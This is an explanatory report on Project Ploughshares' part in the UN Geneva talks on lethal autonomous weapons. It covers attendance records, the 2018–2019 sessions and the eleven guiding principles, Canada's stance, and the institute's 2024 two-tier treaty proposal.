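# Project Ploughshares and the Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapons

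## How the Geneva talks work and what the records show of Ploughshares' attendance

Project Ploughshares is the peace research institute of the Canadian Council of Churches. Since at least 2016 it has followed the United Nations talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Its researcher Branka Marijan appears in the attendance records more often than anyone else from the institute. Ploughshares also belongs to Stop Killer Robots (called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in the 2010s), an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that seeks a treaty on these weapons. By August 2018 the coalition had 76 member organisations in 32 countries, according to its *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2018).

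### The convention, the expert group and the consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. A 1995 protocol pre-emptively banned blinding lasers. In *Report on Activities*, the coalition's coordinator, Mary Wareham (2018), cited it as a precedent for a protocol on autonomous weapons.

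CCW states agreed in 2013 to discuss lethal autonomous weapons and held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In December 2016 they set up a standing forum, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Under the founding decision, reproduced in the United Nations' *Final report* (2017), the group is "open-ended", which in UN usage means that any member state may take part. The "experts" are mostly diplomats, military officers and government lawyers.

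The group's opening session was postponed from April 2017 to August and then cancelled, because states had not paid their dues. Brazil owed most of the money and had paid nothing since 2010. It paid its debt later that year, and the group first met on 13–17 November 2017, with 86 countries attending, Wareham reported. In most years since then, it has held two sessions of up to a week each. The 2026 sessions ran from 2 to 6 March and from 31 August to 4 September, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

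The group decides by consensus, so a text passes only if no member state objects. The group must first adopt its own report this way. The report then goes to the annual meeting of CCW states or to the Review Conference, which meets about every five years and can set a new mandate. Those meetings follow the same practice, so one state can block a proposal at either stage, however large the majority in favour. In 2021, according to Digital Watch, the group could not agree on how to write up its own deliberations, and a summary by the chair went into an annex instead.

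States also disagree about what counts as a "lethal autonomous weapons system", the term used in CCW documents. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) records that some delegations thought a working definition essential, while others thought the talks could go on without one. Much of the argument has moved to the role people should play in using these weapons. The coalition's standard is "meaningful human control", roughly the idea that a person must understand and direct the use of force. Nearly every state that spoke in April 2018 wanted to keep some human control, though various delegations preferred "appropriate", "necessary" or "significant" to "meaningful".

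### What an observer may do

An organisation such as Ploughshares can attend the talks fairly easily. In *Report on Activities*, which covers the April 2018 session, Wareham (2018) noted that the CCW's expert group, unlike other UN groups of the same name, admits registered non-governmental organisations alongside states, UN agencies and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Observers can follow the open sessions and speak when the chair gives them the floor. Five non-governmental delegations spoke in the general exchange of views on 9 April 2018: the coalition itself, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Human Rights Watch, Mines Action Canada and the Dutch peace organisation PAX.

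In 2017 only states could submit official working papers, according to Wareham. In April 2018 the CCW still accepted none from non-governmental organisations, although it accepted one from the Red Cross committee and its website linked to a briefing note by the coalition. By 2026 it had accepted at least one, since UNODA lists a paper from the Human Flag Association, a non-governmental organisation, among that year's numbered working papers. Observers have always been able to hand out their own material. During the April 2018 week, for example, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom produced five issues of a newsletter for delegates.

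Observers can also speak at side events, where their chance to speak does not depend on the chair. These are panels and briefings that states, institutes and campaigners hold alongside the official meeting, often over lunch. Private conversations also matter. Wareham wrote that coalition members met delegates from more than 50 countries during that week in April 2018.

As an observer, Ploughshares can tell delegates that a draft is too weak, but it has no part in the decision. It has no vote and, more importantly, it cannot block the draft as any member state can, since the talks work by consensus.

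### Ploughshares in the attendance records

The coalition drew up delegation lists, usually some days before a meeting, which show whom it expected to attend. The United Nations publishes participant lists, and the group's annual reports name the organisations that took part. The UN records are better evidence of attendance, but they normally combine a year's sessions. Neither source shows what anyone from Ploughshares said.

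| Meeting | Record | Ploughshares |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014, informal experts | Coalition list | No one |
| April 2015, informal experts | Coalition list | No one |
| April 2016, informal experts | Coalition list | Cesar Jaramillo, Branka Marijan |
| December 2016, Review Conference | Coalition list | No one |
| November 2017, GGE | Coalition list in a later report | Marijan |
| April 2018, GGE | Coalition list, UN report, Ploughshares' own account | Marijan on the list; presence confirmed |
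| August 2018, GGE | UN report for the whole year | Present in 2018; August unconfirmed |
| March and August 2019, GGE | UN participant list for the whole year | Marijan; session unclear |
| November 2019, annual meeting | Coalition list | No one |
| March and July 2022, GGE | UN report for the whole year | Not among the organisations |
| 2020, 2021 and 2023–2026, GGE | None that settles the matter | Unconfirmed |

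Ploughshares seems to have come to the Geneva meetings late. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Delegation of Campaign Members* (2014), which the coalition gave to the UN for the first informal meeting, lists 40 people from 12 organisations, none of them from Ploughshares. The coalition's *Campaign Delegation List* (2015) doesn't include anyone from Ploughshares either. Canada had a presence in both years through Mines Action Canada, a separate organisation. The coalition often counted the countries its delegates came from, and "Canada" in such a count need not mean Ploughshares.

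The earliest record is the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign Delegation* (2016) for the meeting of 11–15 April 2016, which lists both Marijan and her colleague Jaramillo. The coalition finalised that list on 8 April, three days before the meeting opened, so either could have cancelled late, but that is not very likely. Neither is on the coalition's *Campaign Delegation* (2016) for the Review Conference that December, which created the expert group. That list again includes Canada among the delegates' countries, and the Canadian organisation on it is again Mines Action Canada.

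Marijan is on the list for the group's first session in November 2017. The list is an annex to a report that Wareham finished in February 2018, so the coalition had time to correct it after the session, but it may have reprinted the version it made beforehand.

Ploughshares' best-documented visit was in April 2018. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign Delegation* (2018) lists Marijan as the only person from Ploughshares, and the official report for the year lists Project Ploughshares among the participating organisations. *Should you worry about Killer Robots?*, a short Project Ploughshares article from the week after the session, describes the institute as one of several civil society organisations "observing the meetings". These sources do not establish that anyone returned for the August session, since the official report does not list attendance separately for the two sessions.

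It is similarly unclear which of the 2019 sessions Marijan attended. The official participant list (United Nations, 2019) places her in the coalition's delegation but covers both March and August. For some delegations, it shows who led at each session, but there is no such note beside her name. The evidence for March is circumstantial. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2020) lists Marijan and Jaramillo among the participants in the coalition's global meeting in Berlin on 22 and 23 March. The Geneva session opened on the 25th, so it would have been natural to go on to it from Berlin. However, Jaramillo is not on the UN list at all.

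*Report on Activities* (Wareham and Kantack, 2020) lists delegates from thirteen organisations for the annual meeting of CCW states that November, but none from Ploughshares. That meeting gave the expert group its mandate for 2020 and 2021, but it was not a session of the group.

The 2022 record suggests most strongly that Ploughshares was absent. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) lists twelve members of the coalition that took part, but not Ploughshares. PAX and Mines Action Canada, which attended regularly in earlier years, are also missing from the list, so the coalition's turnout may have been lower overall in a year when Russia's objections pushed part of the March session into an informal format.

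Official lists can be unclear about which organisation a person belongs to, however. The 2019 list puts Jody Williams, the Nobel peace laureate who chaired the Nobel Women's Initiative, under Human Rights Watch. It lists Folade Mutota only as a member of the coalition, while the Berlin list puts Mutota under an organisation called WINAD. Someone from Ploughshares could therefore have come to Geneva in 2022 under the coalition's name, but it is more likely that nobody from Ploughshares came.

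Project Ploughshares' attendance is unconfirmed for 2020, 2021 and 2023 to 2026, though it may have attended in any of those years. For the two most recent years, the obvious sources to check are the official participant list for 2025 (CCW/GGE.1/2025/INF.1) and the group's final report for 2026 (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3).

### Statements and side events

No statement delivered in Ploughshares' own name has come to light, nor has any side event in Geneva that it hosted or spoke at. Ploughshares did not deliver the coalition's statements from these years. Wareham, who worked for Human Rights Watch, delivered Human Rights Watch's *Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2018) in April 2018 and spoke for the coalition again that August. In 2019 she delivered the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) in March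 and Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Options for the Way Forward* (2019) in August. As a member, Ploughshares presumably agreed with the coalition's general line, but these texts are not evidence of what it chose to say itself.

The speakers at the coalition's own side events in those years also came from other organisations. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Ethical Concerns Over Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2018) describes an August 2018 panel with speakers from Human Rights Watch, the Tech Workers Coalition, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and the Future of Life Institute. Digital Watch's *Public views on fully autonomous weapons* (2019) describes another event with no Ploughshares speaker. For the most recent sessions, UNODA's 2025 and 2026 programmes do not list Ploughshares as an organiser of any side event, but they name few speakers, so Ploughshares could still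 have had a speaker on another organisation's panel.

Ploughshares was in the audience for at least one side event, on human control of autonomous weapons. Its April 2018 article paraphrases a warning given there by Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology and co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, that if governments did not regulate soon, computer engineers and developers would become "de facto policymakers". The article is unsigned, but Marijan probably wrote it, since she was the institute's only delegate on the coalition's list that week.

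The event in the article could be any of three. The first is a session on what human control could look like, held on 9 April by the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of researchers with funding from the German foreign office. Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* (2018) summarises the session, and its subject fits. The second is the coalition's briefing on the same day. Digital Watch's *Defining lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)* (2018) reports that an investor at a coalition event suggested that the investment community might become de facto policymakers before the CCW reached agreement, which resembles the wording of the remark in the article. The investor was evidently Johan Henrik Andresen, chair of the ethics council of Norway's government pension fund, whom Wareham places at the 9 April briefing with a speaker from Asaro's committee. The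 third is the coalition's second briefing, on 11 April, which also had a speaker from the committee.

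## What Ploughshares reported in 2018 and 2019 and what it asked of Canada

Ploughshares covered the Geneva talks in short articles for general readers on its website. In April 2018, it reported that China had offered to support a treaty. In articles from April and July 2019, it doubted that the next session could achieve much. It also criticized Canada's part in the talks in both April articles.

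### China's offer and the chair's four options

At the April 2018 session, China unexpectedly said it would support negotiating an additional CCW protocol to prohibit the use of fully autonomous weapons. Project Ploughshares welcomed this as a step in the right direction, because a major power had said it was willing to accept a binding instrument. It also reported that some analysts thought China meant only offensive uses. That limit matters because defensive systems often have offensive applications, as Marijan pointed out a year later in Project Ploughshares' *More clarity on Canada's views on military applications of artificial intelligence needed*. A ban on use alone would also leave states free to develop and build the weapons.

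Ploughshares counted 26 countries, including China, that wanted to prohibit weapons able to select and engage targets independently. Austria had become the first European country to call for a ban. The total is a little generous, since it groups China with states that wanted a much wider prohibition. Two years later it had grown only to 30, according to Project Ploughshares' *How Canada can get up to speed on the ban* (2020).

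At the last meeting of the week the chair, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, put four options to the delegations. They could:

1. decide that existing law can deal with autonomous weapons;
2. spend more time examining the problem;
3. bring in new rules through a legally binding protocol or treaty;
4. issue a political declaration and code of conduct, which would have moral but no legal force.

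Ploughshares was impatient with proposals to rely on existing law or study the issue further. It thought the declaration, which France and Germany preferred, could exert some moral pressure, but that the risks would remain. It therefore supported the treaty and repeated the coalition's call for states to agree in November 2018 on a mandate to negotiate during 2019.

The group went into 2019 with the exploratory mandate it had held since 2016 but with seven official meeting days, three fewer than before, according to *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter by Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

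### Three disputes in March 2019

Marijan's *Where does the world stand on killer robots?*, published by Project Ploughshares on 2 April 2019, covers the session of 25–29 March. In a message that opened the meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said international law should prohibit machines that can kill without human involvement. Countries with advanced militaries again replied that they saw no need for new rules. Marijan sorted the argument that followed into three disputes.

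One dispute was over whether international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, is already enough to regulate autonomous weapons. A few countries, including Canada, said it was. They argued that a weapon without meaningful human control is already illegal under IHL, so a new treaty would add nothing. Most other countries and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) disagreed. They argued that IHL applies to humans, not machines, and that nobody can hold a computer system accountable under it. Marijan leaned toward this view and asked whether a field commander who activates a system that they do not understand and cannot override is accountable for whatever it does next.

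Defenders of existing law can fairly answer that the commander chose to switch the system on, and that doing so without understanding it may itself have been unlawful, whatever the machine did afterwards. Richard Moyes made a related point in *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), a paper from Article 36, a British non-profit that promotes public scrutiny of weapons. He argued that people can always comply with IHL because they can call off an attack or never launch it.

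But Moyes also described a harder version of the commander's problem. An army might authorise a system with so much freedom that the commander stays formally accountable for an attack without being reasonably responsible for the result. A court would then have someone to blame, but commanders would still not know how well they must understand a weapon before they use it. New rules could set that standard. Marijan made a similarly modest case for regulation, writing that it might bolster IHL and provide clarity.

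Marijan goes too far when she writes in her article that existing IHL "does not cover" autonomous weapons. Delegations agreed that IHL applies fully to all weapons but disagreed about whether it is enough, according to the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019). The summary doesn't give numbers for each side. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin name Australia, Israel, Russia and the United States among the states that wanted no further legal measures, and report that "many states" wanted a binding instrument. This fits Marijan's description of a small group holding out against the rest.

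The dispute over human control was less clear-cut, because most countries wanted to keep some control but disagreed about how much. In Marijan's account, the United Kingdom seemed to suggest that machines might make more accurate decisions than people. The United Nations summary reports that delegations were divided over whether someone must supervise a weapon while it operates. Some pointed out that many weapons already in service do not allow this, a practical difficulty that Marijan's article does not discuss. Others added that every weapon has a point after which nobody can intervene. Australia preferred to speak of a "system of control" that runs from a weapon's design to its use. Campaigners distrusted that idea because an army could satisfy it with rules and targeting directives fixed well before an attack.

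Delegations also disagreed about accuracy. Russia said that autonomous weapons would select targets predictably, and the United States, with support from Australia, said that they could protect civilians better than existing weapons do. Other countries replied that machines make errors and have biases. The question is partly empirical, and the session produced no evidence that could settle it. Chile wanted the group to weigh moral concerns as well as the supposed benefits, a demand that a more accurate weapon would not meet.

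Marijan thought that the few clear opponents of a treaty, including the United States, Russia, Israel and South Korea, would probably ensure that the forum produced "no substantial outcome". A non-binding instrument such as a political declaration remained possible, though some might see it as a way to placate civil society. Germany and others had suggested that a declaration could be an interim step towards a treaty, but Marijan worried there might not be time for a second step.

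### The August session and the eleven guiding principles

Project Ploughshares' July article, *What's new in the world of autonomous weapons?*, contains more good news than the April one, nearly all of it from outside the talks. The Dutch parliament had called for binding international rules, and a new Finnish government had promised to pursue a ban. Nikolai Patrushev, the secretary of Russia's Security Council, had said in April that Russia was ready to help draw up a regulatory framework, but Marijan was wary because Russian diplomats had shown no sign of this at an informal consultation in June. She thought two days of talks in August were unlikely to change the course of the "stalling discussions".

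Her wariness about Russia proved justified. At the session of 20–21 August, the Russian delegation insisted that autonomy is not a key characteristic of autonomous weapons and asked for changes to every paragraph of the draft conclusions. The last meeting ran until 3:08 a.m. Marijan probably attended, since Project Ploughshares' *We need to restart talks on regulating autonomous weapons* (2021) credits her with a photograph of the August meeting.

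The session did produce something, a set of eleven guiding principles. The group had agreed ten of them in 2018 under the heading of "possible" principles. In 2019 it dropped that qualifier and added one more, on human–machine interaction. The principles are not binding, and their opening paragraph leaves the result of future discussions open. These matter most:

- IHL applies fully to all weapons, including any autonomous ones.
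- People must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Armed forces must operate the weapons within a responsible chain of command.
- Human–machine interaction (the new principle) should ensure that any use of these weapons complies with international law. It can take various forms, at various stages of a weapon's life, and the amount required depends on the operational context and on the weapon itself.
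- States must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances.
- States should consider how the technology might help them to uphold IHL.
- The CCW is "an appropriate framework" for the subject.

The other principles cover matters such as hacking, theft by terrorists, and the protection of peaceful technology. The list mostly records what both sides in the March disputes already accepted. Nobody had denied that IHL applies or that people are accountable under it. The principle about upholding IHL reflects a version of the United States' argument that autonomy can protect civilians.

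The group could have gone further by including human control in the new principle, which was the natural place for it. Acheson (2019), who directs Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, describes the negotiations in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control*. The United States objected to any reference to human control, and France, Russia and the United Kingdom were the most vocal in joining it. The phrase disappeared from the draft early on. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador and South Africa tried to restore it, but the consensus rule allowed the objectors to block it. The objectors did accept the phrase "consideration of the human element" elsewhere in the report, and in the early hours the Americans said they were open to discussing human control in future.

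Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin attribute the removal to American insistence alone and list the United Kingdom among the states that offered alternative terms as a compromise. Both accounts can be right, since a delegation may dislike a phrase and still suggest substitutes, but Acheson writes as a campaigner and gives the British less credit. France was in the most awkward position because its armed forces minister had said earlier that year that France would not leave life-or-death decisions to a machine beyond all human control.

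### What the principles were worth

Marijan's forecast about a treaty was right. The Arms Control Association's *Decision on Autonomous Weapons Talks Eludes CCW* (2019) reports that the CCW's annual meeting in November 2019 endorsed the principles but could not agree to begin formal work on a legal instrument. Nearly every state wanted the expert group to meet for 30 days over the next two years. Only Russia insisted on 20, and the states compromised on 10 days in 2020 and between 10 and 20 in 2021. Russia also opposed letting the group "develop" as well as consider aspects of a "normative and operational framework", but it lost that argument. The chair had chosen broad terms so that states with very different aims could accept them.

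The forecast was less exact in other respects. It did not mention the ten principles already under discussion, and its list of likely obstructors left out France and the United Kingdom. The remark about a political declaration proved more accurate than Marijan could have known. France and Germany issued the eleven principles, unchanged, under a declaration of the Alliance for Multilateralism, a diplomatic grouping they had launched. Article 36 observed that this allowed them to say they had kept their promise to work for a declaration.

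Whether the principles counted as a "substantial" outcome depended on what they were compared with. Governments that did not want a treaty, or did not want one yet, could compare them with the start of the talks, when states had agreed on very little. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin saw significant progress because states now accepted that autonomy in weapons cannot be unlimited. The principles also created no legal obligations for their supporters. The ICRC (2019) also welcomed the addition on human–machine interaction, although it thought existing law insufficient.

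Campaigners compared the principles with the treaty they wanted. In its *Statement to CCW GGE meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2019), delivered on 20 August while the report was still in draft, Stop Killer Robots complained of a weak mandate, vague language and the playing down of human control. Article 36 reviewed each principle. It saw no value in affirming that IHL applies, and it criticised the omission of human rights law, which matters when police or soldiers use weapons outside armed conflict. It called the new principle useful, but only as a placeholder for more substantial work. It objected more strongly to the principle about upholding IHL, which implies that armies already comply and that new technology will help them continue to do so. If they already comply, it is unclear what problem the technology would solve.

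Article 36's criticisms are fair, but limited, and they partly fault the principles for not achieving something the text does not claim to achieve. As Moyes himself noted, the opening paragraph presents the principles as guidance for further work. Omitting human control is harder to excuse, since most states supported the idea in some form.

Ploughshares does not appear to have joined in this criticism directly. Nor does it appear to have commented on the eleven principles in its quarterly magazine, *The Ploughshares Monitor*, between autumn 2019 and 2021, although the magazine covered the Geneva talks several times. The closest statement is in its web article from the first half of 2020, *Canada to support a ban on autonomous weapons*, which argues for a binding instrument and adds that "codes of conduct or principles are not enough". The article also mentions a Franco-German plan for a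 set of principles, presumably in place of a treaty. Ploughshares may have meant the eleven principles, but it did not say so.

### Canada

In April 2018, Project Ploughshares wrote that Canada could be a player or a spectator. It praised the Canadian delegation for speaking about the inclusion of women and about gender-based analysis. But all Canada had said about the weapons themselves was that they should have an "appropriate" level of human involvement. Ploughshares objected that this might describe an operator who watches a system with no real ability to intervene. It wanted the government to at least call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

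A year later Marijan found Canada "on the sidelines". Canada made no statement on the first day of the March 2019 session and said little new on the second, except that it was actively researching autonomy in weapons and did not want to prejudge the results. In May she returned to the word "appropriate", which comes from a single sentence in Canada's defence policy. A Canadian rear admiral had told a newspaper that there was "clearly a red line" against connecting AI to weapons, but admitted that the navy had never explicitly set one. Marijan asked whether the red line was official policy and whether every commander understood it the same way.

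The government then seemed to give Ploughshares much of what it wanted. On 13 December 2019 the foreign minister, François-Philippe Champagne, received a mandate letter, which sets out a minister's tasks. His tasks included working with other countries towards a ban on developing or using fully autonomous weapons. Project Ploughshares' *Canada makes banning killer robots a foreign policy priority* (2020) compared the opportunity to the Ottawa Process, the negotiations that led to the treaty against landmines two decades earlier.

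Project Ploughshares made four demands of the government in response. Canada should state its view on human control and openly support "meaningful" human control. It should build support for a ban abroad and at home, where the Department of National Defence might resist. It should drop its position that existing IHL suffices. If the CCW stayed deadlocked, it should work with like-minded states to take the subject to another forum. The demand about human control was the most important because the mandate covered only "fully autonomous" weapons. A government that never defined the human role could support a ban on those weapons without ruling out any weapon it might want to buy.

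Canada did little afterward. Champagne left the subject out of a speech on his priorities in February 2020, and Canada said nothing about it during a week of UN sessions that September, according to Project Ploughshares' *Canada's efforts on responsible AI must include ban on autonomous weapons*. Champagne's successor, Marc Garneau, inherited the mandate, but the next minister, Mélanie Joly, apparently did not. This made little difference, because the government had "never implemented" it, according to Project Ploughshares' *No Canadian leadership on autonomous weapons* (2022). In March 2022 Canada joined the United States and four other allies in proposing what looked like voluntary principles and good practices, but it did not join the 23 countries that wanted limits on certain weapons. Ploughshares suspected that Canada was following the United States and that its defence department wanted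 to keep its options open. Both explanations are plausible, but Ploughshares offered them as inferences.

Canada has since changed its language slightly. In a working paper for the CCW's annual meeting, the Government of Canada (2025) used the phrase "meaningful human control", which Ploughshares had asked for in 2020, but limited it to "where it is required" to uphold the principles of IHL. A month earlier, the Government of Canada's *Statement by Canada* (2025) to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee had praised the expert group's progress. Neither text calls for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

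In *Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, Martin called Canada's position in 2026 "studied ambiguity". Canada spoke in favour of banning fully autonomous weapons but avoided concrete support for negotiating binding rules. By March, more than 70 states, over half the parties to the CCW, had backed negotiations on the "rolling text", the chair's draft elements of an instrument, and Martin urged Canada to do the same. But he gave Canada more credit than Ploughshares had, citing Canada's working papers on algorithmic bias and on regulation based on IHL. "Bystander" is therefore too harsh a word for Canada's part in the technical discussions, though it still fits its stance on a treaty. In November 2026, the CCW states softened their agreement and extended the talks for two more years, according to the Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).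 The extension lets Canada again put off deciding whether to back negotiations.

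## The two-tier treaty that Ploughshares proposed in 2024

Ploughshares proposed a treaty on autonomous weapons in May 2024, in a short submission to the UN Secretary-General. The treaty would have two tiers of rules, one prohibiting some autonomous weapons and the other regulating the rest. Several groups of states had already brought drafts of this kind to Geneva.

### The two-tier approach in the CCW

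Two-tier rules are common in arms control, and the CCW already contains some. Its protocol on incendiary weapons, for example, forbids air attacks with them on military targets among concentrations of civilians but allows some other uses. *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun 2024) explains that states took up the same structure for autonomous weapons. In March 2023, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted draft articles that combined prohibitions with other measures. Two months later, fourteen states, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, proposed a draft protocol. A group of states called the approach "widely supported" in a working paper for the CCW (2025).

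Supporters of a two-tier treaty agreed on its structure more than on its contents. Some proposals would prohibit "fully" autonomous weapons and regulate "partially" autonomous ones. Others would cover development in one tier and use in the other. Bruun, a researcher at SIPRI, uses a simpler division, in which the first tier prohibits weapons and uses that would be unlawful in all circumstances and the second sets conditions for everything else.

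A weapon usually belongs in the prohibited tier because nobody could use it lawfully. It might cause unnecessary suffering, or its users might have no way to direct it at a military target or to anticipate its effects. IHL arguably rules out such weapons already, so even states that see no need for new law can accept prohibiting them. The dispute is over which other weapons to prohibit. The ICRC, Austria and Palestine want to prohibit autonomous weapons that attack people, although IHL allows soldiers to attack enemy combatants by other means.

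### What Ploughshares proposed

Project Ploughshares' *Submission on autonomous weapons systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) responded to a request from the UN General Assembly, not the Geneva expert group. In December 2023 the Assembly, which decides by vote and does not need consensus, had asked the Secretary-General to collect views from governments, civil society and others. Ploughshares replied in its own name, not the coalition's. The submission made five main points and noted that they did not cover everything states should consider.

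Ploughshares wanted a clear prohibition on "antipersonnel weapons", by which it plainly meant autonomous weapons that target people. It also wanted to prohibit autonomy in weapons of mass destruction, such as nuclear weapons. It argued that existing agreements already prohibit these weapons but need strengthening to deal with autonomy. This oversimplifies the nuclear case, because the states that have nuclear weapons have not joined the treaty that bans them. For those states, the rule would be a new restriction on weapons they intend to keep.

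States would sort other systems by risk:

- **High risk:** systems that affect the health and safety of civilians. These include less lethal systems that can still immobilise people or have lasting effects on civilians and the environment. They would need "demonstrable human control in time and space".
- **Moderate risk:** systems that states would regulate to make their functioning transparent. Human control over them must be "clear".
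- **Low risk:** systems for which voluntary best practices could be enough, although human control must again be clear.

The treaty would also prohibit any system that cannot meet the human-control requirement of its category. Ploughshares wanted a "future-proofed" treaty, and this rule could cover weapons that nobody had thought of in 2024. But the rule depends on the meaning of "demonstrable", "clear" and "in time and space", and Ploughshares defined none of them.

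Ploughshares dealt separately with software that supports targeting decisions or generates targets. It thought states could address such software by evaluating whether there is appropriate accountability for the resulting decisions.

### Three cases

The results below come from applying the wording of Ploughshares' rules to particular weapons, which Ploughshares did not do itself. Two of the cases come from a workshop that SIPRI held in Stockholm in January 2024, where government advisers, military lawyers and other experts assessed two imaginary loitering munitions. Such weapons circle over an area until they find something to attack. Bruun describes both cases in detail.

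The Alpha-100 is an anti-armour munition that can spend up to two hours searching 20 square kilometres for tanks and other armoured vehicles. It recognises them by shape, height and heat. Its accuracy is 85% on open ground in good weather, but only 65% in cluttered surroundings. Armies would mainly use it where communications have failed, so nobody could call it back.

The antipersonnel ban would not cover the weapon because it targets vehicles, even though a hit might well kill the crew. Its risk category is less certain. SIPRI's basic scenario has no civilians on the battlefield, which points to moderate risk. In a variation, an army uses an upgraded version against tanks between two villages, which points to high risk. The army would then have to demonstrate control in time and space. The weapon could meet this requirement if it means setting limits on area and duration before launch,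 but the treaty would prohibit the weapon if someone must be able to intervene throughout the flight.

Ploughshares' wording supports either reading. The experts in Stockholm split over much the same point. Many wanted people to be able to cancel an attack until the last minute, while others thought constant supervision was desirable but not legally required.

The upgrade uses machine learning, which raises its accuracy to 95%, and it shuts itself down if it detects a civilian object within 20 metres of the target. About half the experts would still have ruled it out, because its users could not understand well enough how it recognises a tank. Ploughshares explicitly asked for transparency only in moderate-risk systems, though it presumably wanted at least as much from high-risk ones.

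The Beta-100 is an antipersonnel munition that attacks soldiers in trenches. It circles for up to 20 minutes looking for uniformed, visibly armed people, and its software holds fire if it detects someone's arms raised above their head. Ploughshares' treaty would prohibit it regardless of its accuracy or where an army used it. The result is clear because nobody has to assess the risk or decide how much control is enough.

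The rule is harder to apply to weapons that target objects people are using. Another version of the anti-armour munition SIPRI describes attacks pick-up trucks with a mounted turret, whose gunner may be in plain view. Ploughshares did not define "antipersonnel", so it is unclear whether its treaty would cover this weapon. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a more precise rule, which would prohibit autonomous weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, as well as those whose target profile represents a person. This rule would probably allow the truck-hunting munition, but the ICRC would prohibit it separately by limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars.

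A target-recommendation system searches surveillance data and suggests people or buildings to attack. If an officer approves each suggestion and a pilot carries out the strike, the system is not itself an autonomous weapon, because a person decides on the attack. Ploughshares' proposed treaty would therefore allow it, subject to an evaluation of accountability.

The submission leaves open who would make that evaluation and whether it would come before or after the strike. It also sets no minimum for the officer's own checks. An officer who approves hundreds of suggestions a day may be formally accountable without having judged any of them properly. Ploughshares' coalition, Stop Killer Robots, recognized this problem in autonomous weapons, arguing in a statement on 4 March 2026 that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Ploughshares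 would have done better to require such control over targeting decisions here too.

If the army removed the officer and sent the software's suggestions straight to an armed drone, the software and drone together would be an autonomous weapon, and Ploughshares' ban would apply if they targeted people. Article 36 (2025) warned that a definition of autonomous weapons should not imply that all the functions sit in one physical unit.

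### How the risk categories would work

Ploughshares wanted states to develop the categories but did not explain who would assign each weapon to one. The state that builds or buys the weapon would probably do it, since many states already review the legality of new weapons. That state would have an obvious reason to choose a lower category, and other governments could seldom check its choice because armies keep test results secret. A treaty could reduce the problem by listing examples or setting up a technical committee, but some states would resist outside scrutiny. In September 2026, for instance, Türkiye insisted that nothing in the expert group's report should require states to share source code or training data, according to an automatic transcript by the United Nations.

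It is also unclear whether a weapon's risk category is fixed or changes with its use. Ploughshares defined high risk by the effect on civilians, which depends heavily on where an army uses a weapon. But it applied the control test to "systems", as if each had a fixed category. If the category is fixed, the anti-armour munition is subject to the same rules in an empty desert as in a suburb. If it changes with use, commanders must classify every mission, and the treaty could prohibit a munition one day and allow it the next.

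Bruun's account of the workshop suggests a way to combine the two. Most of the experts accepted one source of unpredictability but worried when a weapon had more, for example if it used machine learning and also operated near civilians. A treaty could therefore restrict particular combinations of weapon, target and surroundings, as the CCW's incendiary protocol does. This would be less tidy than three levels of risk, but easier for a commander to follow.

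The voluntary practices for low-risk systems make more sense as an addition to a binding minimum, since Ploughshares had written in 2020 that codes of conduct were not enough. Low-risk systems would still need clear human control, and the treaty would prohibit those that could not meet this requirement. Ploughshares also observed that states already have other forums for exchanging voluntary measures, so the practices need not be in the treaty. Leaving the practices voluntary makes the choice of category more important, because a state that labels a weapon low risk would avoid most of the binding rules.

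### The rolling text on human control

The chair's draft, the rolling text, also has two tiers but no risk categories. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December that delegates discussed in March 2026, would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons if people cannot use them in compliance with IHL, or cannot anticipate and limit their effects as IHL requires. Other autonomous weapons would need "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

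That phrase is as vague as Ploughshares' "in time and space", but the text lists measures that make it somewhat more specific. Armed forces should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention. It should also let people deactivate it in time, or have a mechanism to destroy or deactivate itself. Such a mechanism would work for SIPRI's anti-armour munition, since a timer would still run when nobody could contact the weapon.

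Under the Ploughshares proposal, any system that cannot meet the control requirement would be illegal. The rolling text has no such rule, as Human Rights Watch pointed out in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026). The difference may be small in practice, because the effects of an uncontrollable weapon usually cannot be limited either. It would matter for a weapon that behaves predictably but leaves people no real judgement over individual attacks.

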